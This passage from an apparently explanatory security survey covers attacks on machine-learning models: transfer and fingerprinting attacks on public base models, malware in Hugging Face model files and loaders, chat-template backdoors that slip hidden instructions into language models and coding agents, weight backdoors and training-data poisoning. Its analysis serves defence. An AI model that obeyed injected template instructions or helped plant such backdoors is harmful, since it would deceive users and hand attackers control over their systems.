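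An integrator who downloads a model and rounds its parameters to make it run faster probably gains no protection, because the rounded copy was as useful to the attacker as the original. Keeping the parameters private helps more, but in this experiment an attacker who trained their own network of the same design still needed less than a third as many queries as one with no model. That attacker also had the same training data as the target, which a real attacker may lack.

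Further training on the same data did little to stop the attacks. After 200 extra passes through the data, a simple one-step attack lost about a third of its ability to transfer, while a stronger multi-step attack still transferred almost perfectly. The average number of queries needed for an attack rose from 20 to 70, which would hardly hinder an attacker.

The results on commercial services were mixed. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced device models that were functionally identical to the server models, and the attack succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. Google's AutoML supplied the device model in a format that does not support calculating gradients, so Hong and colleagues had to approximate them. They succeeded on 20% of pictures, no better than the 23% they achieved without a published model. The cloud service also accepted only whole-number colour values, and rounding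 removed many of the small changes. An attacker who recovered the parameters from the file might do better, but practical obstacles such as the file format can evidently prevent an attack that works in the laboratory from succeeding.

File classifiers follow the same pattern as image networks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing ten bytes fooled the public copy of Magika 90% of the time and a privately retrained copy 35% of the time. The rate against the retrained copy rose when the attacker trained several substitute models and looked for changes that fooled all of them.

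### When only the base model is public

Integrators often adapt a public model to a task its maintainer never considered, because they have too little data to train a model from scratch. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, built a system to recognise 65 people from ten photographs of each. It was right 93% of the time when they started from a public face model, but little better than guessing when they started from random weights.

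Integrators usually copy the base model's layers, freeze most of them and train only the last one or last few. They keep the new layers private, and the finished system has different labels from the base model, so access to the base model seems to give an attacker little help. When Wang and colleagues took pictures that made the base model output the wrong label and tried them on the adapted systems, fewer than 0.3% worked.

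They got much further by ignoring the labels and attacking a layer in the middle. Suppose an attacker wants a face recognition system to mistake them for a colleague. They run the colleague's photograph through the public base model and record the numbers that come out of the last frozen layer. Then they adjust their own photograph until it produces nearly the same numbers. The private layers receive only those numbers, so if the match were perfect they would have to treat the two photographs alike, however the integrator had trained them. Write $x$ for the attacker's photograph, $x_t$ for the colleague's and $T_K$ for the output of the base model's layer $K$. The attacker looks for an altered photograph $x'$ that solves

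$$\min_{x'}\;\|T_K(x')-T_K(x_t)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x)<P,$$

where $d$ measures how different the two pictures look to a person and $P$ is the most distortion the attacker will accept. The attacker never sees the private layers or their training data, and sends the system a single picture.

Wang and colleagues tried this on four systems, each adapted in whichever way gave the best clean accuracy:

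| Task | Layers frozen | Attacker's chosen label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The 100% result for irises has little to do with the method, because almost any disturbance changed that system's answer. The column for the attacker's chosen label is better evidence, and it suggests that fine-tuning every layer stops the attack.

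Another of their experiments undermines that conclusion. They followed a tutorial for PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit, and fine-tuned every layer of a network that distinguishes ants from bees. The attack still worked 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when the layers were frozen. The tutorial's training was short and gentle, so the weights barely changed. An integrator's report that a model was fine-tuned is therefore very weak evidence that it resists this attack.

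Some integrators also lack the data to retrain more of the model. With 50 photographs per person, the face system was 97.7% accurate when only the last layer was new, but 19.1% accurate when two more layers had to be retrained. Small organisations benefit most from a public base model, and they also have to keep their version closest to the original.

Text classifiers inherit weaknesses too. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked classifiers built on GloVe and BERT, two public models that turn language into numbers. They used a limited number of queries to learn which words changed a classifier's answer, and could then alter any number of texts without querying it again. With GloVe, the attack worked on 97% of film reviews and 80% of news articles in a fake news test. A classifier built on BERT labelled 78% of real news articles fake after they were shortened.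 Keeping the base model secret would not have removed this last weakness. It may have little to do with BERT, since a classifier can learn from its own training data that fake articles are shorter.

### Does fine-tuning protect newer models?

Base models have changed since 2018, and many are now *encoders*, networks that learn from large unlabelled datasets to turn an input into a list of numbers. Integrators use these numbers for many kinds of tasks. Two studies from 2026 found that weaknesses in public encoders can survive fine-tuning, though their findings differ on how much.

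*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea as the face attack, but trained a second network to alter any picture so as to push it towards one the attacker had chosen. The attacker did not need to know what task the encoder would serve. After users had fine-tuned the encoders, the altered pictures still received the attacker's chosen label between 84% and 100% of the time on average, depending on the encoder. Lei and colleagues' explanation is that the encoder has nearly finished learning, so fine-tuning changes it little, which is similar to what the ants and bees result suggests.

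These rates probably overstate the attack's success, because the fine-tuning test covered only six of the ten encoders in the main experiment and left out the two that had resisted best on the same pictures. The encoders were also small and trained on tiny images. The attack worked on CLIP, a much larger model trained on images with captions, but that was a separate test without fine-tuning.

In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) found a smaller but still worrying effect in models that recognise imagined movements, emotions or epileptic seizures from EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their attacker had a public encoder and 20 labelled recordings of each class, and sent no queries to the private model. On average, the attack lowered accuracy by 31.8 percentage points when the integrator had frozen the encoder and by 14.0 points after full fine-tuning. Random noise mostly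 had little effect.

Full fine-tuning thus removed more than half of the damage for general-purpose encoders. It gave no protection with an encoder designed for imagined movement, where the attack still lowered accuracy by 49 to 60 points after fine-tuning. Cong and colleagues suggest that a specialised encoder keeps more of what matters for the task. If so, the base model best suited to an integrator's purpose would also be the most useful to an attacker.

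The medical danger is harder to judge. The attacker must be able to alter the digital signal before the model reads it, and anyone with that much access to a hospital's equipment has other ways to do harm. Several of the private models also performed poorly before any attack. The fine-tuned seizure detectors scored 59% to 68% on new patients, when guessing would score 50%, and no hospital should rely on such a detector even if nobody attacked it.

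### Finding out which base model a service uses

In all of these attacks, the attacker knows the base model. Two studies found that a service's answers can reveal which base model it uses, so an integrator may not be able to hide it.

Wang and colleagues made images that cause the last frozen layer of a particular base model to output zeros. If a service is built on that base model, its later layers receive no information about the image, so it gives nearly the same score to every class. A service built on another base model gives its usual uneven scores. This method identified the base model of all seven systems they tested, but it works only if the service reveals its scores, and many services return only a label.

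In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) identified a service's base model using only the labels it returned. For each candidate base model, they paired ordinary photographs with artificial images that the candidate converts into almost the same numbers. If a service gives both images the same label in most pairs, it probably uses that candidate. With seven candidates and frozen layers, the method identified the base model of all 126 systems. Fifty pairs per candidate were enough, for a total of 700 queries. That is fewer than Hong and colleagues needed to attack a single picture without a related model, and the attacker has to identify the base model only once per service.

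The method is less reliable for systems built on a base model outside the seven. It correctly gave no answer in 13 of 18 such cases and named a wrong model in the other five. Its accuracy also tended to fall as integrators fine-tuned more layers. Attackers now face far more than seven candidates, but they may not need a fingerprint if the integrator publicly names its base model. A maintainer who discovers a flaw in a base model could also use the method to find the services that inherited it.

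### Should maintainers keep models secret?

The argument against publishing a component is that attackers can then try millions of inputs on their own computers without paying for queries, raising an alarm or losing an account. In the CIFAR-10 results above, an attacker without a related model needed about 3,000 queries for a 28% chance of success, while an attacker with the model itself needed 14 for near-certain success.

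People who favour openness reply that secrecy does not last. A model is a file, and Magika's weights take up about a megabyte, so one careless employee or intruder can permanently end the secrecy. If a company puts its model on customers' phones, anyone willing to take the app apart can extract it. Attackers can also use a service's answers to train a substitute, and the fingerprinting results show that they may be able to download most of the target instead. In a security talk described in InfoconDB's *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, researchers said that keeping a model in the cloud can give a "(false) sense of security" for this reason.

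Openness also lets defenders look for faults. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the team that attacked Gmail acknowledge that releasing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that it lets researchers study a real system and develop better defences. They hope their work will encourage others to publish security tools.

Their own case supports this less than it first appears to. Most of the team had helped make Magika and could have found the same weakness if Google had never released it. The outsider who reported a misidentified file is a better example of what publication can achieve, but that report left the general weakness in place. Open-source software benefits from outside scrutiny because a bug report usually leads to a patch, but researchers can find many failures in a fragile model before anyone knows how to fix the cause.

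Cryptographers once had a similar argument. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern ciphers meet this standard. Their designs are public, and their users rely on a short random key that they can replace whenever they suspect a leak.

Kerckhoffs's principle counts against a company that relies on hiding its model, because the whole model in effect becomes the key. It is a poor key because replacing it means training another model, every answer the service gives reveals something about it, and an attacker can build a rough copy from similar data. A copy that matches 70% of the target's gradient signs gives an attacker most of what a working attack needs, whereas knowing half the digits of a cipher key doesn't help an attacker read a message if the unknown half is long enough.

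The principle does not justify publishing everything either, because it depends on something staying secret. Before the repair, Gmail's copy of Magika had no key, and an attacker knew as much about the network as Google did.

The equivalent of a cryptographic key would be small, random and easy to replace, and knowing everything else about the system would not help an attacker. The random seed of a private training run is small, but attacks transfer between models that differ only in their seeds. A secret choice of which bytes to read is easy to set, but the Magika researchers found that an attacker could narrow it down by sending test files and watching the results. Gmail's current method, which scrambles the bytes with a secret key, comes closest, and the researchers say that the public model gives an attacker no advantage against it. However, the network has to be trained on bytes scrambled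 with one particular key, so replacing the key means retraining the network. Nobody has a mathematical argument for the method's strength like those that support modern ciphers.

Even a perfect key would not stop an attacker who relies only on queries. Someone who wants to get a file past a mail filter can open an account, send themselves altered copies and see which ones arrive. Guessing keys does not help someone read an encrypted message, because there are too many possible keys.

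## What can be hidden in a downloaded model's files and weights?

An attacker who can alter a model before the integrator downloads it can add a weakness of their choice, or use the download to break into the integrator's computers. Someone who can alter only the model's inputs has to find a weakness that is already there.

Several parties often handle a model before it reaches production. The maintainer trains it, sometimes on a rented service or from somebody else's base model, and uploads the files to a hub such as Hugging Face. Volunteers round the weights to make smaller copies and upload those under their own names. The integrator downloads a version, loads it with a software library, perhaps fine-tunes it, and deploys it. Later the maintainer publishes an update. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that developers are tempted to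 install such updates without much inspection.

Whoever trains a model can put a backdoor in its weights, and anyone who makes a smaller copy of it can change anything in the file. A stranger can also upload a fake under a name that resembles the maintainer's. If the library that loads the model has a flaw, even a settings file that looks harmless can run an attacker's code.

### Files that run code

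Saving a model means converting the objects in memory into a sequence of bytes, a process called *serialisation*. Loading the model reverses this process. Many models use pickle, a format built into Python, which stores instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can run other code, so a malicious pickle file can start a program while the model is still loading, with all the permissions of the person who loaded it.

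Hugging Face scans uploads for such files, but attackers have got past the scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that ran them. The security company ReversingLabs discovered both. Their makers used an unusual compression format and deliberately broke each file partway through. The malicious instructions came before the break, so they still ran, but the scanner reported an error and missed them. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

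*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a cruder fake that an individual researcher found in March 2026. It was presented as Qwen2, a language model, but contained no weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file. Anyone who checked the file size could have seen that it was not a language model, but it was still downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished.

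Some models come with their own loading script, an ordinary program that the user has to run. The best-known malicious example imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI released in April 2026 to find and remove personal information in text. The security company HiddenLayer found the fake on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake's creator had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script first ran decoy code to look like a real loader. Then it fetched a command from a public website, which led to the installation of a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository, and a scan of the repository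 would not have found it.

The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Downloading the files did no harm unless the user ran the script on Windows, and HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people did. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* cites the 244,000 downloads as proof of how widely a clumsy attack can spread, without mentioning that most of them may be fake.

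An integrator could not have judged this model by its documentation or popularity, because the attacker had copied the documentation and had probably bought the popularity or generated it automatically.

### Chat templates

A language model comes with a *chat template*, a small program that runs before every reply. It combines the user's message with any other instructions and marks who wrote each part. GGUF, a popular format that packs a whole model into one file, stores the template with the weights. An attacker who edits the template can add instructions to the model's input that the user never sees. This could affect a language model that screens messages for fraud, but not a file classifier such as Magika, which has no chat template.

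Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in the chat templates of 18 models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They added fewer than ten lines to each model's template and did not change the weights. When a message contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the template inserted a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the researchers found no measurable loss. In a demonstration with a coding agent, another phrase made the agent write a web page containing code that stole login credentials.

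Filters that check the user's message did not help, because the malicious text came from the template. Restricting what code a template can run would not have helped either, since the template only added text, as templates normally do. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be easier to misuse this way. Hugging Face's scanners flagged none of the altered files. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, before publishing, but neither had committed to a fix by then.

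In November 2026, a researcher found malicious templates in public use. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), published by the security site Malspark, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts.

One account had uploaded two models with a Windows program attached after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs GGUF models does not read. The program could log keystrokes, steal passwords and control the computer remotely. The models' templates were harmless at first, but a few days later the account holder replaced them with templates that instructed the models to begin every reply with a command. A user who pasted the command into Windows would unpack and start the hidden program. The other account's three models targeted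 people who let a coding agent run commands. If a message contained the words "What is", the template instructed the agent to download and run a script.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün explains in an article whose title nevertheless calls them victims. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026) adds that loading a model was not enough to infect a computer, and that anyone who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that prompts people to start it. Hugging Face had removed all five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

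The scan found only five malicious models among 3.27 million, but the true number is probably higher. It looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes in models that were online that day, so it could not have counted the fake privacy filter, which Hugging Face had removed in May. A template that only made answers slightly worse would be harder to recognise than one that contained an instruction for an agent to run a script. Backdoors in the weights also cannot be found by reading templates.

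### Flaws in the loading library

An integrator who refuses pickle files and loading scripts still depends on the library that reads the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Leaving it off, as it is by default, is supposed to stop a model's publisher from running code on the user's computer. Many companies' security policies rely on this setting.

Pluto Security found a way around it. The library copied every entry in a model's configuration file into its own settings, including an internal setting that could name a repository of extra code. The library then downloaded that code and ran it without prompting the user. An attacker therefore needed to add only one line to a configuration file, and the model's weights could be genuine.

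*CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security narrows this to versions released between August 2025 and March 2026, and only on computers that also had an optional package called `kernels`. It counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. The smaller number is the better guide to how many installations an attacker could have reached, although those installations probably include many of the powerful servers that attackers want most. The real attack that Pluto Security cites, the fake privacy filter, did not use this flaw.

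Hugging Face released the fixed version on 4 March 2026 and mentioned the fix only briefly in its release notes. The database entry appeared 81 days later. Until then, an integrator who relied on the database to learn about flaws had no reason to update urgently. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

The same protection failed in another part of the library. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records that in version 5.2.0, an attacker's repository could run code while the library loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. Library flaws are at least easy to fix once found, because the integrator only has to install a new version.

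### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights needs no malicious code. The attacker trains the model on ordinary examples with correct labels and adds copies of some of them that carry a trigger and the label the attacker wants. Let $D$ be the ordinary examples, $P$ the ones the attacker copies, $\tau$ the trigger and $t$ the attacker's label. With $\ell$ for the size of an error, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

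$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\;+\;\sum_{x\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\tau),t\big).$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs, and the second rewards the attacker's chosen answer on inputs that contain the trigger. The two hardly conflict, because ordinary inputs do not contain the trigger.

The linear gun detector is the simplest example of this. Suppose one of its inputs is the brightness of a corner pixel that is black, with a value of 0, in every ordinary photograph. The attacker gives that pixel a weight of −5. On ordinary photographs the weight multiplies zero, so the scores and clean accuracy do not change. When a seller sets the pixel to 1, a pistol's score drops from 1 to −4 and the listing goes live. The seller does not have to calculate anything, and the same pixel works on every photograph.

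In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks to give handwritten digits an attacker's chosen label when a bright pixel appeared in one corner of the image. They first checked that this corner was always dark in ordinary images. The networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time when the pixel was present. Their error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and sometimes fell.

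They then trained networks to read American traffic signs and to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit if it had a small sticker on it. They tried three stickers:

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limits | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
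| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages look normal, at least for the square and the flower. But all three networks became noticeably worse at recognising real speed-limit signs, which might have made an integrator suspicious if they had a clean network for comparison. Most integrators don't have one, which is why they download a model. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

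In these experiments the attacker controlled the whole training process. An outsider who slips examples into someone else's training data can also plant a backdoor, but has less control over the result.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

A backdoor can survive when integrators retrain part of a downloaded model, as they often do. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs, froze the layers that process the image and trained new final layers on Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than one built from a clean American network. With the sticker on the signs, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, because the frozen layers still contained neurons that responded to the sticker and disrupted the new layers.

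The damage was smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an average accuracy drop of 25%, but the researchers had to amplify the neurons that reacted to the sticker to get a drop of about that size. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to between 65% and 68%, which an integrator might notice. The original backdoor made the network read stop signs as speed limits, but in the Swedish network it only caused more mistakes, so the attacker no longer controlled the answer.

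Ji and colleagues designed a backdoor to keep producing a chosen answer after retraining. They altered the base model and left the attacker's photograph unchanged, whereas Wang and colleagues altered a photograph to make the base model confuse two people. Ji and colleagues changed a small number of weights, chosen because they strongly affected how the model processed the attacker's photograph and had little effect on how it processed other inputs. The attacker did not need to know what the integrator would build on the base model or what data the integrator would use.

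With the best setting of the attack, the results on three systems were:

| Task | System gave attacker's chosen answer | Accuracy difference, original task | Accuracy difference, integrator's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 98% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Spoken digits | 96% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Faces | 97% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

The differences in accuracy between the tampered and honest models are so small that training the same honest model twice could produce them. The attack also survived when the integrator retrained every layer. In the skin lesion system, its success rate leveled off at about 96% after 400 passes through the data. Retraining tended to erase changes near the end of the network, so the attacker had to hide them in the middle layers.

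This attack is triggered by one particular input, rather than by a pattern that can be added to any input. Ji and colleagues made the backdoor tolerate noise and blur, but they did not test new photographs of the same person. The 97% figure is therefore more relevant to an attacker who can upload a prepared image than to one who has to stand in front of a camera. The attack is also less suited to large-scale fraud. When the researchers built in ten triggers for skin lesions, all ten worked in 90% of attempts, and the accuracy difference on the integrator's task rose to 1.2 points.

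### The limits of detecting backdoors

Some backdoors leave traces. By comparing the traffic sign networks' responses to images with and without the sticker, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was there. An integrator cannot make this comparison without knowing what the trigger looks like. Other researchers have developed statistical methods that look for unusual patterns in how a network represents its training examples. These can expose backdoors planted through corrupted data, but an integrator who has only the weights cannot use them because they require the training data.

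Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can do much better. Their first method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker builds a model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If $h$ is the honest classifier, with answers $+1$ and $-1$, the backdoored one is

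$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature,}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the paper's example, a dishonest company trains a bank's loan-approval model. The company can then sell rejected customers a tiny change to their application, such as changing the amount requested by a few pence. The change encodes a valid signature, which makes the model approve the loan.

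The bank could discover the backdoor by testing only if it happened to try a valid signature. If that takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or $3\times 10^{38}$, a common standard in cryptography, a bank that tested a billion applications a second for a century would get through only about $3\times 10^{18}$. Seeing some altered applications would not help the bank create another. The backdoor can also survive further training.

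Someone who inspected the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore developed another method, where the attacker uses the correct training algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. Nobody can feasibly tell the resulting model from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But this proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks, but only if the attacker first obfuscates the network by transforming it so that nobody can work out how it functions.

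Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a skilled attacker can build a classifier backdoor that no feasible test will find. A test that finds nothing therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. Robustness tests have the same limit, since an attacker could supply a classifier that nobody can tell from a perfectly robust one, even though the attacker knows how to make an adversarial example for every input. These results support the paper's conclusion that anyone who uses a model trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk. Its other conclusion, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, is too strong as a description of everyday practice, because not every backdoor is of this kind and many real attackers will use simpler methods.

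Integrators can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input may destroy the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can work when the integrator knows how much the trigger changes the input, but an attacker who knows about the noise can design a trigger that withstands it. A company that pays a contractor to train a model can ask for proof that the contractor followed the agreed procedure and used random numbers the contractor did not choose. This does not help an integrator who downloads a finished model from a stranger.

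### What file formats, scans and signatures establish

Safetensors is a file format that stores a model's weights as plain numbers, with no instructions to run, so an integrator can be confident that the weights file itself will not start a program. The loader also rejects files with extra bytes at the end, which would have stopped the trick with the hidden Windows program. But the numbers can still contain a backdoor. The chat template is in a separate file and can still contain hidden instructions, as Düzgün points out. The flaw that Pluto Security found was in the handling of the configuration file, so a safe format for the weights would not have prevented it.

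A clean scan means the scanner found none of the things it checks for. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five models in November. Düzgün found them with a tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and trailing bytes without running anything. The tool can also rebuild a file without the hidden material, but it does not change the weights, so any backdoor in them remains.

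Comparing a file with the original is more reliable than looking for signs of malware. A *hash* is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing a single byte of the file changes it completely. Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that compares the hash of a template with that of the publisher's original and shows any differences. Hugging Face could do this on a large scale, because its 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, few enough for people to review each one. An integrator can also record the hash of the version they tested and refuse any other. This would have blocked the November attackers' later change to the templates, but not the program already in the file.

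To sign a model, the maintainer calculates the file's hash and signs the hash with a secret key. An integrator who has the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. This check reveals any later change, even one as small as those Ji and colleagues made, which testing would almost certainly miss. It does not show that the signer is honest. Whoever uploaded the fake privacy filter could have given it a valid signature, which would have helped only an integrator who checked whether the key belonged to OpenAI.

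A developer's signature also stops being useful once somebody converts the model, because it covers only the original file. Large developers usually publish full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF versions that people run. Even an honest volunteer can produce a harmful version, because an attacker can train a model that behaves normally at full size and misbehaves once somebody rounds its weights. Ordinary software has a standard, SLSA, for recording each step from source code to finished program with cryptographic proof. Fogel and colleagues found no equivalent protection for chat templates.

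None of these checks would make a copy of Magika harder to fool, because the fault is in the model that Google meant to publish.

A *bill of materials* is a list of everything that went into a product. For a model, it can include the base model, the training data, the libraries and the exact version of each. It does not show that any of these is safe, and it can be incomplete or wrong. It is useful when somebody announces a problem. An integrator checking whether the Transformers flaw affected their systems had to find every computer with both a vulnerable version of the library and the optional package. With an accurate list, that takes one search. The same list would show which products to withdraw if a base model turned out to have a backdoor, including those built on a fine-tuned and renamed copy.

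## How can a classifier be corrupted through its training data?

An attacker who cannot alter a model's files may still be able to alter the data it learns from. They can do this before release, when the maintainer collects training data, often from public websites or datasets assembled by strangers. They can also do it after release, when an integrator retrains the model on user reports, live traffic or files from a feed shared by many security companies. Tampering with the original data can affect everyone who uses the released model, whereas tampering with the retraining data affects only the integrators who use it, though the attacker can try again each time they retrain.

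### Choosing data for a model that does not exist yet

Unlike an evasion attacker, who faces a finished model, a poisoner has to choose data first, knowing that the defender will then fit a model to it. Write $D$ for the honest training data, $P$ for the attacker's additions, $\ell$ for the size of an error and $G$ for how well the finished model serves the attacker. The attacker's problem has two levels:

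$$\max_{P}\;G\big(f_{\hat\theta(P)}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(P)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

The inner problem is the defender's ordinary training, which picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that fit all the data best. The attacker controls only the poison $P$ and has to predict how it will affect those parameters. Solving the attacker's problem exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate $P$, so attackers use approximations or rules of thumb.

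### How a few messages change a spam filter

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, is simple enough to work through by hand. It gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email) and 1 (typical of spam). If $S_w$ of the $S$ spam emails in the training set contain the word $w$, and $H_w$ of the $H$ legitimate ones do, the score is

$$p(w)=\frac{S_w/S}{S_w/S+H_w/H}.$$

Suppose a company's training set has 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "refinance" appears in nine of the spam emails and one of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.90. A spammer with a few accounts at the company sends them eight emails containing the word and marks all eight as "not spam". The word now appears in nine of 1,008 supposedly legitimate emails, and its score falls to 0.50. SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so "refinance" no longer counts as evidence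 of spam. The eight mislabeled emails make up only 0.4% of the training set. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which makes little difference here.) Changing the score of a common word is much harder. For a word in 500 spam emails and 50 legitimate ones, lowering the score to 0.50 would take 900 mislabeled emails.

An attacker can also raise the spam score of a word that appears mostly in legitimate email, and this requires no false labels. Suppose "tender" appears in nine legitimate emails and one spam email. If the attacker sends eight junk emails containing the word and the recipients correctly mark them as spam, its score rises from 0.10 to 0.50.

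Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, used this second method to make SpamBayes reject legitimate email. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the email its staff receive. In their *dictionary attack*, each junk email contains a long list of ordinary words. They trained the filter on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam, and added 101 attack emails with 90,000 words each. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate emails, an error rate at which most people would switch it off.

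The attack emails made up only 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. An attack of 204 emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original emails combined.

A *focused attack* is smaller and harder to notice. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid might send junk emails that mention the rival's name, products and staff. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such emails to a set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of that email 60% of the time, though this percentage is rough because they tried only 20 targets. *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, by Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz, applies the idea to online elections, where an attacker could try to keep voting emails from reaching chosen voters.

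### Poisoning malware classifiers with harmless files

Companies that build malware classifiers need millions of labelled files, and many of these come from feeds that anyone can submit files to. Several antivirus engines label each file, so an attacker cannot choose the labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attack can work without false labels. The attacker adds a pattern to harmless programs and submits them. The engines correctly label them harmless, and a classifier trained on the feed learns to associate the pattern with harmless files. The attacker then adds the same pattern to malware so that the classifier will judge it harmless.

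Severi and colleagues tested this on EMBER, a public collection with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. Each file is described by 2,351 features, such as its size. They first let the attacker set any feature. With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a pattern of eight features, a classifier built from decision trees recognised less than 3% of the marked malware, all of which it had recognised before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

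A real program stops working if somebody changes its features arbitrarily. Severi and colleagues found 17 features that their tool could change in Windows programs, and limiting the attacker to these weakened the attack. With the more effective patterns, the decision trees still recognised 56% of marked malware and a neural network recognised 41%. Only about two thirds of the malware they successfully marked still worked, but an attacker can test the files and send only the working ones. The method also worked on malicious PDFs and Android apps.

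Attackers may also be able to influence the labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe *label spoofing*, in which an attacker adds tiny malicious-looking fragments to harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines flag them. A classifier trained on those labels learns to classify legitimate software as malicious.

The attack on Gmail's filter did not alter Magika's training data, but that data came from sites that accept files from strangers. Magika's developers left out flagged files, but that rule would not exclude poisoned data like the harmless programs Severi and colleagues used.

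### Public data before release

Few maintainers build a large dataset from scratch. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) notes that thousands of researchers reuse the same popular datasets, so corrupting one can affect many models. Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get bad examples into the data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) identifies two ways an attacker could do this.

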